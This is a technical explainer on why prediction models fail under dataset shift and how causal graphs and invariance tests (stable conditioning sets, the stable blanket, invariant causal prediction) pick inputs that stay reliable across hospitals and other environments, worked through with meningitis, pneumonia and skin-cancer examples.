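# Prediction that holds across environments: stable conditioning sets, counterfactual variables and the confounding assumptions behind them

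## Why does a prediction model fail when it moves to a new environment?

A prediction model estimates something unknown about a case from recorded data. For example, a hospital might use blood pressure and current medication to predict whether a patient has a dangerous infection. Developers fit such a model to past records and usually test it on a portion they held back. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) criticizes this test because both sets of records come from the same distribution, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will work at a hospital with different patients or practices.

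An *environment* is any setting with its own joint distribution of the variables, such as a hospital, a country, or the same hospital two years later. *Dataset shift* occurs when the environment where a model is used (the *deployment environment*) differs from the one that supplied its training data. The model can then lose much of its accuracy, even if it was fitted correctly. One line of research in statistics and machine learning tries to anticipate such losses using knowledge of causes and effects, and to build models only on relationships that stay the same across environments.

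### A screening model for meningitis

In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) illustrate the problem with the example of a hospital that wants to screen patients for meningitis, the target T. Meningitis can make blood pressure, Y, drop dangerously low. Beta blockers, C, lower blood pressure too. Smoking, D, raises the risk of meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. The records contain Y and C but not D. Doctors and hospitals differ in how readily they give beta blockers to smokers, so the prescribing policy p(C|D) changes from place to place.

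Medication therefore helps predict meningitis in two ways. If a patient has low blood pressure and takes no beta blocker, the drug cannot be the cause, so meningitis is more likely. This relationship is physiological and holds in every hospital. Patients on beta blockers are also more likely to smoke, at least where the training data came from, and smokers get meningitis more often. This second relationship depends on local prescribing. A model fitted to both blood pressure and medication uses both relationships, and it keeps using the second when it moves to a hospital with a different prescribing policy.

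The errors fall unevenly across patients. In a related example involving lung cancer, chest pain, aspirin and unrecorded smoking, Subbaswamy and colleagues expect the model to systematically misclassify patients who take aspirin. An average over all patients could hide much of this error.

Something similar has happened with real data. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, describe a case that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. A model trained on hospital patients to predict death from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for asthmatics, because the hospital's admission policy made them more likely to go directly to intensive care. The original study was meant to support triage, the decision about whom to admit, which is made before any patient has received intensive care. If used for triage, the model would have marked a vulnerable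 group as low-risk.

### Graphs, equations, confounders and colliders

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The screening graph has four arrows: D → T, D → C, T → Y and C → Y. Each arrow runs from a *parent* to its *child*, and a node's *descendants* are all the nodes you can reach from it by following arrows forward. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, so the graph is usually called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

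The arrows missing from a causal graph matter as much as those drawn. By leaving out an arrow from C to T in the screening graph, we assume that beta blockers neither cause nor prevent meningitis. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, stresses that every missing arrow is a claim based on expert judgement, and advises investigators to present several graphs where experts disagree.

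Each node also has a *structural equation*, which gives the variable as a function of its parents and an independent noise term. The noise represents everything else that affects the variable. The graph shows which parents are in the equation but not the equation's form. In the screening example, moving to another hospital changes the equation for C but not the other three.

D is a *confounder* of C and T, meaning that it causes both. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates confounding with an imaginary study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Wealthier and better educated people own more books and also see the dentist more often, so the association appears even though bookshelves have no effect on gums.

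Y is a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Once we know a collider's value, learning about one of its causes helps us infer the other. Bashir and colleagues use the example of gum disease, which bacteria or a faulty immune response can cause. If someone with very clean teeth has the disease anyway, a faulty immune response is the likely cause. Inferring meningitis from low blood pressure without medication uses the same reasoning.

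### Which paths are active

A *path* is a chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It is *active* if the two variables can be statistically dependent along it, given what one conditions on. To condition on a variable is to work with its known value, as a model does with each of its inputs. Three rules, which Bulbulia lists together, settle the matter:

- **Chain**, X → M → Z: active, unless one conditions on M.
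- **Fork**, X ← M → Z: active, unless one conditions on M.
- **Collider**, X → M ← Z: inactive, unless one conditions on M or on a descendant of M.

A longer path is active only if it is open at every node. If no active path joins two variables, they are independent in the data given the same conditioning set. This step from the graph to the distribution is an assumption, known as the Markov assumption and stated in *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025).

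Now take a screening model with C and Y as its inputs. Two paths lead from C to T.

The path C ← D → T is a fork. Conditioning on D (smoking) would close it, but the hospital never recorded smoking, so the path stays active and medication carries information about meningitis. The path C → Y ← T has a collider at Y (blood pressure) and is active only because the model uses Y as an input.

Subbaswamy and Saria call C ← D → T an *unstable path* because it contains the arrow D → C, and the prescribing policy behind that arrow can change between environments. The path C → Y ← T is stable because both its arrows stand for medical effects, and p(Y|T,C) is the same in every environment. Ordinary training cannot separate the two paths, because the records from one hospital contain only the total dependence of T on C at a given blood pressure. A model that minimises average error on those records will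 use all of that dependence. Subbaswamy and Saria call a variable such as C *vulnerable* if an active unstable path joins it to T. Simply deleting C from the inputs is not enough, for reasons explained in the discussion of how to find a safe set of variables.

The pneumonia model failed even though there was no confounder. Its unstable path was a chain from asthma through intensive care to survival, and this path was active because the model's inputs did not include who received intensive care.

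### Selection bias

An unstable path can also come from how patients enter the data. Suppose a local clinic treats people with chronic heart disease. Patients who take beta blockers and do not have meningitis then rarely visit the hospital, so few of them appear in its records. Subbaswamy and Saria represent this with a node S, where S = 1 means the patient is in the dataset. Both medication and meningitis affect S, which gives the path C → S ← T.

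S is a collider, and every patient in the training data has S = 1. Using these data therefore means conditioning on S, so the path is active whatever the modeller does with the other columns.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people have meningitis, and half of the sick and half of the healthy take beta blockers. The rate of meningitis is then 10 per cent both with and without the drug, so medication does not help predict the disease. If the clinic keeps nine in ten of the healthy beta-blocker patients away from the hospital, only 45 of those 450 people remain in the data, along with the 50 sick patients on the drug. The rate of meningitis among recorded patients on beta blockers is now 50 in 95, or 53 per cent, while among the others it is still 10 per cent. A model trained on these records would treat the medication as a strong warning sign, which would be wrong in a town without such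 a clinic.

Epidemiologists have known one version of this for decades as Berkson's bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes it as a spurious negative association that appears in a sample of only hospital patients, between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population.

Selection bias and a changed prescribing policy can look alike in the data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a change in the distribution of the target given the inputs may come from a changed mechanism, a shift in a hidden confounder or selection, and that these causes look the same statistically but need different remedies. A hospital that sees its model's accuracy fall therefore needs to know how the data arose to find out what changed.

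### The example in numbers

A linear version of the screening example makes it possible to calculate what goes wrong:

- D = e1
- T = D + e2
- C = w·D + e3
- Y = T + C + e4

The four noise terms e1 to e4 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. T is now a degree of illness instead of a yes or no, C is a dose, and Y is best read as the *fall* in blood pressure, since both illness and medication increase it. The number w represents the prescribing policy, and it is 2 in the training environment but may take any value later. A negative value means that doctors avoid giving beta blockers to smokers.

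This example simplifies a simulation by Subbaswamy and Saria. They draw the remaining weights at random, use noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and vary w from −3 to 7 across 100 test environments. Their supplement misprints the equation for C by putting C on both sides. The main text defines C as a multiple of D plus noise, as we do here.

The covariance of C and T is w, and that of Y and T is 2 + w. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlations that a developer would find in three different hospitals:

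| Policy w | Correlation of C and T | Correlation of Y and T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| −2 | −0.63 | 0 |

The correlation between medication and illness changes sign across the hospitals, although medication does not affect illness in any of them. The last column shows that blood pressure alone is useless for detecting the illness at w = −2, even though one unit of illness lowers blood pressure by one unit in every hospital. This happens because the direct effect T → Y contributes 2 to the covariance and the path Y ← C ← D → T contributes −2, so the two cancel.

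An active path therefore makes dependence possible but does not guarantee it. Researchers who want to infer a graph from data usually assume that such exact cancellations do not occur. This assumption is called *faithfulness*, and Bulbulia notes that it cannot be tested directly from observed data. In this example, faithfulness fails for Y and T at only one value of w.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

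An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. The notation do(C = 4) means replacing the equation for C with C = 4 for every patient and leaving the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into C. The resulting distribution is called an *interventional distribution*, and it can differ sharply from the distribution among patients who happen to have C = 4. In the training hospital, patients on a high dose are sicker than average because many of them smoke. Giving everyone a high dose would not make anyone sicker, so p(T | do(C = 4)) equals p(T). Removing the equation for C also removes w.

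A *counterfactual* is the value a variable would have had for an individual, whose actual values are already known, if some of the variable's causes had been different. An example is the blood pressure a treated patient would have had without taking beta blockers. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* distinguishes three questions: Pr(y | x) for what is, Pr(y | do(x)) for what would follow from an action, and Pr(y_x | x′, y′) for what would have followed from x in a case where x′ and y′ actually occurred. To answer the third, one keeps the person's noise terms fixed, changes the cause and recomputes the effect. This requires the form of the structural equation, not just the graph. The answer can never be compared with an observation of the same person at the same moment, because only one of the two treatments took place.

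### Reacting to a shift or preparing for it

*Reactive* methods need data from the deployment environment, typically patients' features without diagnoses. They then give more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients, or select features that behave similarly in both environments. *Proactive* methods use no deployment data. Much of the current literature uses other names for nearly the same division. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) defines domain generalisation as the attempt to build transportable models without samples from the deployment distribution, and contrasts it with domain adaptation.

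Researchers are still developing reactive methods. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) adjusts a trained classifier using unlabelled test samples. It assumes that the causal factors behind the label keep their distribution and their relationship with the label, and that only the non-causal factors change. The screening example fits this assumption poorly, because the only cause of T in the graph is smoking and the hospital has no record of it.

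Reweighting has a related problem. In its basic form, it corrects for *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but their relationship to the target does not. A new value of w changes both. Unlabelled patient data from the new hospital would show that doses and blood pressures are distributed differently there, but would not directly show how either now relates to meningitis.

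A more practical objection is that developers often don't know where a model will be used, and collecting a sample at each new site takes time, during which patients may already be receiving predictions. Proactive methods avoid the wait, but they have to assume something about what can change. Some assume that the new distribution lies within a fixed distance of the old one. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues object that these methods guarantee nothing beyond that distance, and in medicine they want protection against shifts of any size. Causal methods aim for this by allowing a particular mechanism to change without limit while the others stay fixed. When these methods start from a known graph, someone has to specify which mechanism can change, which in the screening example means marking the arrow from D to C.

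## Which observed variables are safe to use when the causal graph is known?

If you know the causal graph and which mechanisms can change, you can find safe inputs by tracing paths. A set of observed variables Z is a *stable conditioning set* if p(T | Z), the distribution of the target T given Z, is the same in every environment. A model that learns this distribution in one hospital can move to another without refitting. Its average error may still change, since the new hospital may have more patients whose T is hard to predict.

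### Two graphical tests

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues give two conditions that together make p(T | Z) stable: no active unstable path joins Z to T, and the mechanism that generates T is stable. To apply them, one marks every arrow into a variable as unstable if the variable's whole mechanism can shift, or only the arrow from one cause if just that cause's influence can shift.

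Subbaswamy and Saria use a coarser rule that counts every path through an unobserved variable as unstable. This requires less knowledge but excludes some stable paths. For example, an unrecorded gene might raise the risk of both an illness and a symptom by the same amount in every environment, and the rule would still exclude the path between them.

The second test uses a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with an extra node for each mechanism that may differ between environments. Each extra node points to the variable its mechanism generates. These nodes are usually called selection nodes, but they have nothing to do with how patients enter the dataset, so we write them as Δ to distinguish them from the S of selection bias. In the screening example, the prescribing policy varies, so the diagram includes Δ → C. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues call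 a predictor stable if it is independent of all the selection nodes. For a conditioning set Z, this means that no active path joins Δ to T given Z, so once you know Z, also knowing the patient's hospital doesn't help you predict T.

The two tests usually agree, but the first can miss a shift in a cause of T that is not among the inputs. Suppose smoking is more common in some towns than in others, and we predict the same average risk for everyone, using the empty set of inputs. This set passes the first test because no path runs from the inputs to T and the equation for T has not changed. But meningitis is more common where more people smoke, so p(T) is not stable. The selection diagram is the safer test because it reveals this instability through the active path Δ → D → T.

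Separation in the graph guarantees stability, but Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that stability does not imply separation unless faithfulness holds. The linear screening example comes close to a case of stability without separation. If we regress T on Y alone, the slope is (2 + w) / ((1 + w)² + 3), which is 1/3 at w = 2 and at w = −1. A developer who compared the slopes in those two hospitals would conclude that blood pressure is a stable predictor. But the slope is 1/2 at w = 0 and zero at w = −2. Even between the two hospitals with equal slopes, p(T | Y) differs, since the mean squared error around the line is 0.67 at w = 2 and 1.67 at w = −1.

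### Removing variables in order of path length

With many variables, checking every possible set by hand is impractical. Subbaswamy and Saria's Algorithm 1 starts with all observed variables except T and removes the vulnerable ones. In round k, it checks each active path of k arrows that starts at T and ends at a variable still in the set, and removes that variable if the path is unstable. The number of rounds is one less than the number of variables in the graph.

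They demonstrate it on a larger version of the screening graph. C is now a chronic condition such as heart disease, and A is the treatment, such as beta blockers. Smoking, D, is still unrecorded and affects both T and C. The condition affects the choice of treatment, and T, C and A all affect blood pressure, Y. Age, X, is a risk factor for T and affects blood pressure. The relationship between smoking and the chronic condition, p(C|D), can vary between environments.

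| Round | Active unstable path | Removed | Still in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | X, C, A, Y |
| 2 | T ← D → C | C | X, A, Y |
| 3 | T ← D → C → A and T ← D → C → Y | A, Y | X |
| 4 and 5 | none | none | X |

The paths to A and Y run through C, so including C as an input blocked them and removing it opened them. Deleting the variable that shifts is therefore not enough, because blood pressure and treatment then act as proxies for the chronic condition and bring back the same unstable information.

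It also explains why the order matters. If the algorithm checked the paths with three arrows first, C would still be blocking them, so A and Y would pass. The algorithm would then remove C without rechecking A and Y, leaving an unstable set.

According to Theorem 1 of the same paper, the final set never has an active unstable path to T. The proof is meant to show that removing a variable v in round k cannot open an unstable path of k or fewer arrows to a variable still in the set. Dropping an input never opens a collider, so any newly opened path must pass through v as a chain or a fork. If a path takes k arrows to reach v and then continues to another variable, it has more than k arrows, and a later round will find it. If the other variable lies on the way to v, beyond the unstable part of the path, an earlier round has already removed it.

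The proof has a gap, because T may also be connected to v by a second, shorter route. Suppose a vaccine, V, prevents T, and T causes fever, F. Unrecorded frailty, U, affects both vaccination and fever, and vaccination policy differs between hospitals. In round 3, the path T → F ← U → V is active because F is an input, so the algorithm removes V. Removing V opens the path T ← V ← U → F, which also has three arrows, but round 3 is the last. The algorithm therefore returns fever alone, which is unstable, even though vaccination alone is stable.

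An easy repair is to run the algorithm again on its own output until it removes nothing more. In this case, that also removes fever and leaves the empty set. A later step in Subbaswamy and Saria's method reconsiders each removed variable, and it would then put vaccination back. Their own screening graph does not have this problem, and age is a stable input there.

### When the model needs another variable

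Making a prediction stable sometimes requires adding an input rather than removing one. In the pneumonia case, the policy for admitting patients to intensive care changes, so the selection diagram contains Δ → I → M, where I is intensive care and M is death. Only conditioning on I blocks this path. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the distribution of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been stable if the data had recorded who received intensive care.

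Some invented risks of death show what the extra variable does:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 4% | 10% |

Asthma raises the risk of death both with and without intensive care. Suppose the hospital that supplied the training data sends 90 per cent of asthmatics to intensive care and 10 per cent of everyone else. The death rate is then 6.5 per cent among asthmatics and 9.4 per cent among the others, so a model without the intensive care variable predicts a lower risk for asthmatics. If nobody received intensive care, the rates would be 20 per cent for asthmatics and 10 per cent for the others.

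Removing asthma from the model would hide the reversal but leave the model unstable. If one patient in ten has asthma, the overall death rate is 9.1 per cent under the training policy and 11 per cent without intensive care. The four risks in the table are the same under both policies, so a model that learns them can be used under either.

At triage no one has been admitted, so the developer would have to enter "ordinary ward" for every patient and interpret the result as the risk of death without intensive care. This interpretation is valid only if admission and death have no unrecorded common cause, and severity on arrival is an obvious candidate.

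### The stable blanket

If there is no hidden confounding and the mechanism of T does not shift, the largest stable set contains every feature except the children of T whose mechanisms shift and the descendants of those children. Niklas Pfister and colleagues named this set the *stable blanket* in 2021.

The rule allows a shifted cause of T as an input, because conditioning on the cause blocks the path from Δ through it to T. It excludes shifted effects of T and their descendants, because a shifted effect is a collider between Δ and T, and conditioning on it or any of its descendants opens that path. If the hospital in the screening example had recorded smoking, the stable blanket would consist of smoking, medication and blood pressure. Medication is included even though it shifts, because it is not an effect of meningitis.

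Kostin and colleagues work through a skin-cancer example with two causes of the disease and two symptoms. The patient populations differ in skin tone, which shifts one of the symptoms. The other symptom may or may not shift. In their linear version it does not, and the equations are:

- T = X1 + X2 + noise
- X3 = T + noise (the shifted symptom)
- X4 = T + noise (the unshifted symptom)

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, both causes and the first symptom are higher by an amount t, in addition to whatever T passes on to the symptom. Models trained on the old population then have these mean squared errors in the new one:

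| Inputs | Error in the new population |
|---|---|
| The two causes (parents of T) | 1 |
| Causes and unshifted symptom (stable blanket) | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Each row follows from averaging estimates of T. The sum of the causes and each symptom estimate T with independent errors of variance 1, so the average of two estimates has error variance 1/2 and the average of three has error variance 1/3. When the first symptom moves by t for reasons unrelated to T, the average of three moves by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the squared error. The shift in the causes does not increase the error because T moves with them.

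The parents are a popular choice for a stable model because no shift elsewhere can affect the equation for T. In this example, using only the parents doubles the error without making the model more stable. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study people who react to a predictor, such as drivers who pick a different car colour to get a cheaper insurance quote. They prove that the blanket is never worse than the parents in any environment they allow. Their blanket is narrower and contains only the parents of T, its permitted children and those children's other parents. The features it leaves out add nothing to the prediction once the model has these.

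A model that uses variables outside the blanket can still do better. In the skin-cancer example, a model with all four features beats one with only the blanket as long as t is below about 1.2. But Kühne and colleagues show that if the shifts can be strong enough, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the blanket model. Strong enough means, roughly, that some possible shift makes the excluded variables useless for predicting T while leaving the blanket variables as they were.

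They also construct a case where this fails. One can think of it as a laboratory test that is always right on one machine and wrong one time in ten on another. Staff may choose the machine based on the patient's true condition, T, and their policy varies between hospitals. The machine is then a shifted child of T and the result is a descendant of the machine, so the blanket excludes both and the blanket model has no variables left to use. If half the patients are ill, it predicts a 50 per cent chance of illness for everyone and has a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that treats the first machine's results as certain and the second's as 90 per cent likely to be right has an error of at most 0.09 under any policy. Yet p(T | machine, result) varies between hospitals, so instability alone does not prove that a variable will do harm.

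### Hidden common causes

Finding the stable blanket requires a correct graph, including any unmeasured confounders. Kühne and colleagues encountered this problem with real data from a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device with an adjustable coloured light and sensors at three positions. They predicted a yes/no variable computed from the first infrared sensor, while the readings at the third position could be manipulated. The device's documentation suggests a graph in which the blanket contains only the light's colour setting.

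However, the sensors remained dependent on each other even for a given colour setting, which contradicts that graph. The researchers suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. If it is added to the graph, the blanket also includes the two sensors at the second position, and a model with these extra inputs made smaller errors. A method that searches data for stable sets without a graph picked the same inputs. Here the mistake in the first graph made the predictions less accurate, but a missing confounder can also make an unstable set look safe.

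With hidden confounders there may also be no single largest stable set. Consider two recorded features, F and G, and two unrecorded causes, U1 and U2, in the path

T ← U1 → F ← U2 → G ← Δ.

Both F and G are colliders. A model can use either one alone, because the other keeps the path closed, but using both opens it. So {F} and {G} are both stable sets, and both are maximal, meaning that neither can be enlarged and stay stable. Choosing between them is easy here because G alone carries no information about T. In a larger graph, a developer may have to fit a model for each maximal set and compare them. Kostin and colleagues, citing earlier work by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, report that d features can give as many as 2^(d/4) maximal sets, which is over 1,000 for 40 features.

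Adding a direct cause of T to a stable set never makes the set unstable. If an active path led from Δ to that cause, it would continue along the arrow into T, and the set would already have been unstable. Every maximal stable set therefore contains all the recorded direct causes of T, which narrows the search.

### When nothing useful is left

In the original screening example, medication and blood pressure are recorded but smoking is not, and the relevant path is Δ → C ← D → T. Medication is a collider on this path, so using it as an input activates the path. Using blood pressure also activates it, because blood pressure is a descendant of medication. Only the empty set is stable, and only if smoking is equally common everywhere. Subbaswamy and colleagues reach the same result for their lung cancer example, which has the same structure.

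A model with no inputs predicts the average for every patient. In the linear version, its mean squared error is 2 in every hospital. A regression on medication and blood pressure has an error of 0.55 in the training hospital. A developer who insists on a stable conditioning set gives up this reduction in error.

If the mechanism of T itself shifts, no conditioning set is stable, not even the empty one. The selection diagram then contains the arrow Δ → T, and conditioning on other variables cannot block a direct arrow. Suppose a vaccination campaign makes meningitis rarer among smokers and non-smokers alike, while the effect of meningitis on blood pressure stays the same. Suppose also that a given drop in blood pressure occurs in 90 per cent of patients with meningitis and 10 per cent of those without. If the share of patients with meningitis falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the share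 among those with the drop falls from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent.

In this example, the effect of the disease on blood pressure, p(Y | T), is still stable, but p(T | Y) is not, and predicting T by conditioning on Y relies on p(T | Y). Methods that search for stable features usually assume that this kind of shift does not occur. The graph surgery estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues, which predicts from an interventional distribution, can handle some of these cases.

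## How can stable variables be found from data when the graph is unknown?

Developers often lack a causal graph they trust. If they have data from several environments, they can instead test each subset of features for stability. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) used this idea to find the causes of T. Other researchers have since used it to choose the inputs of a prediction model.

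### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues call their method *invariant causal prediction*. It needs records of T and the features, each labelled with its environment, and has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the features, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that p(T | S) is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets for which the test does not reject this hypothesis.
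3. Report the features that belong to every subset kept.

The method assumes that some subset S* is stable. In the linear version, T is a weighted sum of the features in S* plus independent noise, with the same weights and noise distribution in every environment. The direct causes of T form such a set if the equation for T never changes and T shares no unrecorded cause with its recorded direct causes. An unrecorded cause of T is acceptable if its distribution is the same in every environment and no active path connects it to the recorded causes. The environments can otherwise differ in any way, and the analyst doesn't need to know which variables changed.

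The environments must not be defined by something that T affects. Peters and colleagues studied what causes people to complete a degree, using data on 4,739 American pupils. They split the pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college, which was determined before anyone graduated. Splitting them by later income would have been invalid, because completing a degree can affect income.

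If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the reported features are all in S* with probability at least 1 − α. S* is one of the subsets tested, so the test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, the reported features must all be in S*, because they belong to every subset kept. Mistakes about other subsets cannot break the guarantee, because wrongly keeping a subset can only shorten the final list. The method therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests. However, the list is often empty, and the guarantee then holds trivially.

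Peters and colleagues propose two tests for linear models. The slower one fits a regression to all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across environments.

They tested the method on yeast, using 160 measurements of ordinary yeast as one environment and strains with a single deleted gene as the other. They held back some deletions to check the answers. The method predicted eight pairs of genes in which one should affect the other. Six were right, whereas random guessing would be right about 9 per cent of the time, and the rival methods got at most two of their top eight right. The result depended partly on a rule that discarded any target gene for which no subset fitted well. With a looser version of the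 rule, 9 of 21 pairs were right.

### The search in two hospitals

Suppose the training data for the linear screening example come from two hospitals, one with prescribing policy w = 2 and the other with w = −3. Regressing T on each subset of the recorded features gives these coefficients:

| Inputs | Hospital with w = 2 | Hospital with w = −3 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 2 | yes |
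| C | 0.40 | −0.30 | no |
| Y | 0.33 | −0.14 | no |
| C and Y | −0.36 for C, 0.55 for Y | −0.67 for C, 0.52 for Y | no |

Only the empty set passes, so the search selects no variables. This is correct, since neither medication nor blood pressure causes meningitis, and it matches what the graph implied.

If the hospitals had recorded smoking, D, four subsets would pass: the empty set, {D}, {D, C} and {D, C, Y}. The search would still return nothing, because the empty set shares no features with the others. Smoking causes meningitis here, but a change in prescribing policy gives no evidence of it. If smoking were also more common in one hospital, the empty set would fail and the search would return smoking.

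A developer who wants good predictions would instead use {D, C, Y}. Predicting from this set gives a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for smoking alone and 2 for no inputs. The set includes blood pressure, an effect of T, so it would be wrong as a list of the causes of meningitis.

### Choosing a subset for prediction

In 2018, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and colleagues adapted the search to prediction. Their method also tests every subset, then picks the passing subset with the lowest error on held-out data. They prove that a predictor based on a stable subset S has the lowest possible worst-case error over all environments that share the same p(T | S). Kühne and colleagues point out that this family of environments depends on S, so the guarantees for different stable subsets are hard to compare because they cover different environments.

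Also in 2018, Sara Magliacane and colleagues considered a developer who has features from the deployment environment but no values of T, and so cannot test whether p(T | S) has changed there. Their method tests the available data for independences between variables, then checks whether S is stable in every causal graph consistent with the results. This requires faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly.

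With a few labelled cases from the deployment environment, the developer can also compare the candidate subsets directly. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues find that n labelled cases are enough to pick the best of M candidates reliably only if its error is lower than the others' by roughly log(M)/n. If the gap is much smaller, no procedure can reliably match the better of even two candidates, however much training data there is. Halving the gap roughly doubles the number of labelled cases needed.

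### When people react to the prediction

The deployment environment may depend on the model. Kühne and colleagues describe this as a *prediction-intervention game*, a type of Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. A leader, such as an insurer, publishes a rule for predicting T, in this case whether a driver will make a claim. A follower, such as the driver, sees the rule and changes some features to suit their own aims. The leader's loss is the prediction error after that change.

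A driver may get a lower quote by installing safety features, which make a claim less likely, or by choosing a different colour of car, which does not. A rule based only on the direct causes of T prevents drivers from lowering their quotes by changing colour. If T is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, the rule also has the same mean squared error whatever the drivers do. The stable blanket does at least as well for the two kinds of follower that Kühne and colleagues analyse, and the insurer doesn't need to know exactly what the drivers want.

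Without a graph, the insurer would have to find these variables by comparing training environments. But drivers react only after the insurer has published its rule. If no earlier data include people who chose a colour to get a cheaper quote, the data give no basis for rejecting colour in a stability test. Kühne and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that followers, here the drivers, can change only variables whose mechanisms already vary between environments.

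### Which subsets pass when the environments differ enough

Under three assumptions, Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes exactly which subsets are stable. The first assumption is that the mechanism of T never changes. The second, which Patel calls parent activation, is that every subset that omits a direct cause of T is unstable between some pair of environments. The third, which he calls descendant activation, is that the same is true of every subset that contains a descendant of T. The stable subsets are then those that contain all the direct causes of T and none of its descendants, so the set of direct causes is the smallest stable subset.

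The two activation conditions already contain much of this conclusion. The remaining step is that adding a non-descendant to the direct causes keeps the set stable, which follows because T is independent of its other non-descendants given its direct causes. The theorem is still useful for finding what went wrong in a particular case. In the two hospitals with smoking recorded, parent activation fails because the empty set passes, and descendant activation fails because {D, C, Y} passes.

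When both conditions hold, every stable subset gives the same predictions, because the extra variables add no information about T beyond its direct causes. We therefore don't have to choose between finding causes and predicting well. A stable subset can predict better than the direct causes only if it includes an effect of T, such as blood pressure, that stayed reliable in all the environments.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replace the accept-or-reject test with a probability for each subset. In their method, Bayesian Invariant Prediction, every subset S starts with a prior probability p(S), and the data update it:

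p(S | data) ∝ p(S) × ∏ g(T | S) / p_e(T | S)

The product has one factor per patient. The denominator is the distribution of T given S in that patient's environment, and g is the same conditional distribution in the pooled data. If S is stable, the two are equal and every factor is 1. Otherwise the pooled distribution fits worse and the product shrinks as the data grow.

In the two-hospital example, suppose that the noise is normal, the hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients, and we use the linear version of the method. Each patient then multiplies the product by about 0.76 on average for {C} and about 0.90 for {C, Y}. If {C, Y} and the empty set started with the same prior probability, {C, Y} is about 50,000 times less probable than the empty set after 100 patients.

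Wu and colleagues prove that the probability concentrates on the true stable subset as the data grow, and faster when the environments differ more. Their proof assumes that only one subset is stable. Patel's result implies there are usually several, since adding any non-descendant to the direct causes gives another. All of them have a product of 1, so more data cannot separate them and the prior keeps influencing the result.

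### The cost of the search

A set of p features has 2^p subsets. In the education study, 13 features gave 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 passed. Only a high test score and a father with a college degree showed a clear positive effect on the chance of completing a degree. Exact Bayesian Invariant Prediction also has to go through all 2^p subsets. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Gu and colleagues that finding an exactly stable subset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

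The simplest way to save time is to stop testing if the empty set passes, because invariant causal prediction will then return no variables regardless of the other test results. This does not help a developer who is looking for the most predictive subset.

Another option is to discard most features before the search. For each yeast gene, Peters and colleagues first selected ten candidate causes out of about 6,000 genes and then tested the 176 subsets of at most three. The tests cannot recover a true cause that the first step discards. If the first step keeps all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

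Wu and colleagues avoid listing the subsets by using an approximation that gives each feature its own probability of belonging to the stable subset. They ran it on 6,169 yeast genes without first discarding any, and report that it predicted more accurately than the existing methods they compared it with.

Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, use a generative model to sample promising subsets of variables. They score each subset by its average prediction error plus a penalty for variation in that error between environments. They report better accuracy after a shift on several real datasets. However, they fit a separate predictor in each environment before comparing errors, which can hide an unstable relationship. In the two hospitals, separate regressions on medication and blood pressure have errors of 0.55 and 0.52, so the penalty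 is tiny even though the coefficient of medication nearly doubles in size. This unstable pair would score better than the empty set unless the penalty had an enormous weight. Malarkkan and colleagues also steer the sampling with stability scores based on invariant causal prediction, which may reduce the problem.

### Training environments that are too alike

If all the training hospitals have the same prescribing policy, every subset passes. Invariant causal prediction then returns no variables, which is unhelpful but safe. A developer looking for the most predictive passing subset would choose medication and blood pressure. A model trained on those two variables at w = 2 has a mean squared error of 0.55 at w = 2, 1.54 at w = −3, and 2.4 at w = −5, where predicting the average for everyone would give 2.

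Peters and colleagues prove that their method finds all the direct causes in a linear model with normal noise if, for example, each feature has an environment in which an intervention fixes that feature alone at a value other than its usual mean. In some graphs, intervening on a single direct cause is enough to reveal all of them, unless the coefficients happen to cancel.

In their example of such a cancellation, T is the sum of two causes and noise, and the second cause equals noise minus the first. The first cause therefore raises T directly and lowers it by the same amount through the second. Setting either cause to zero does not change the distribution of T, so the empty set passes and the search misses both causes.

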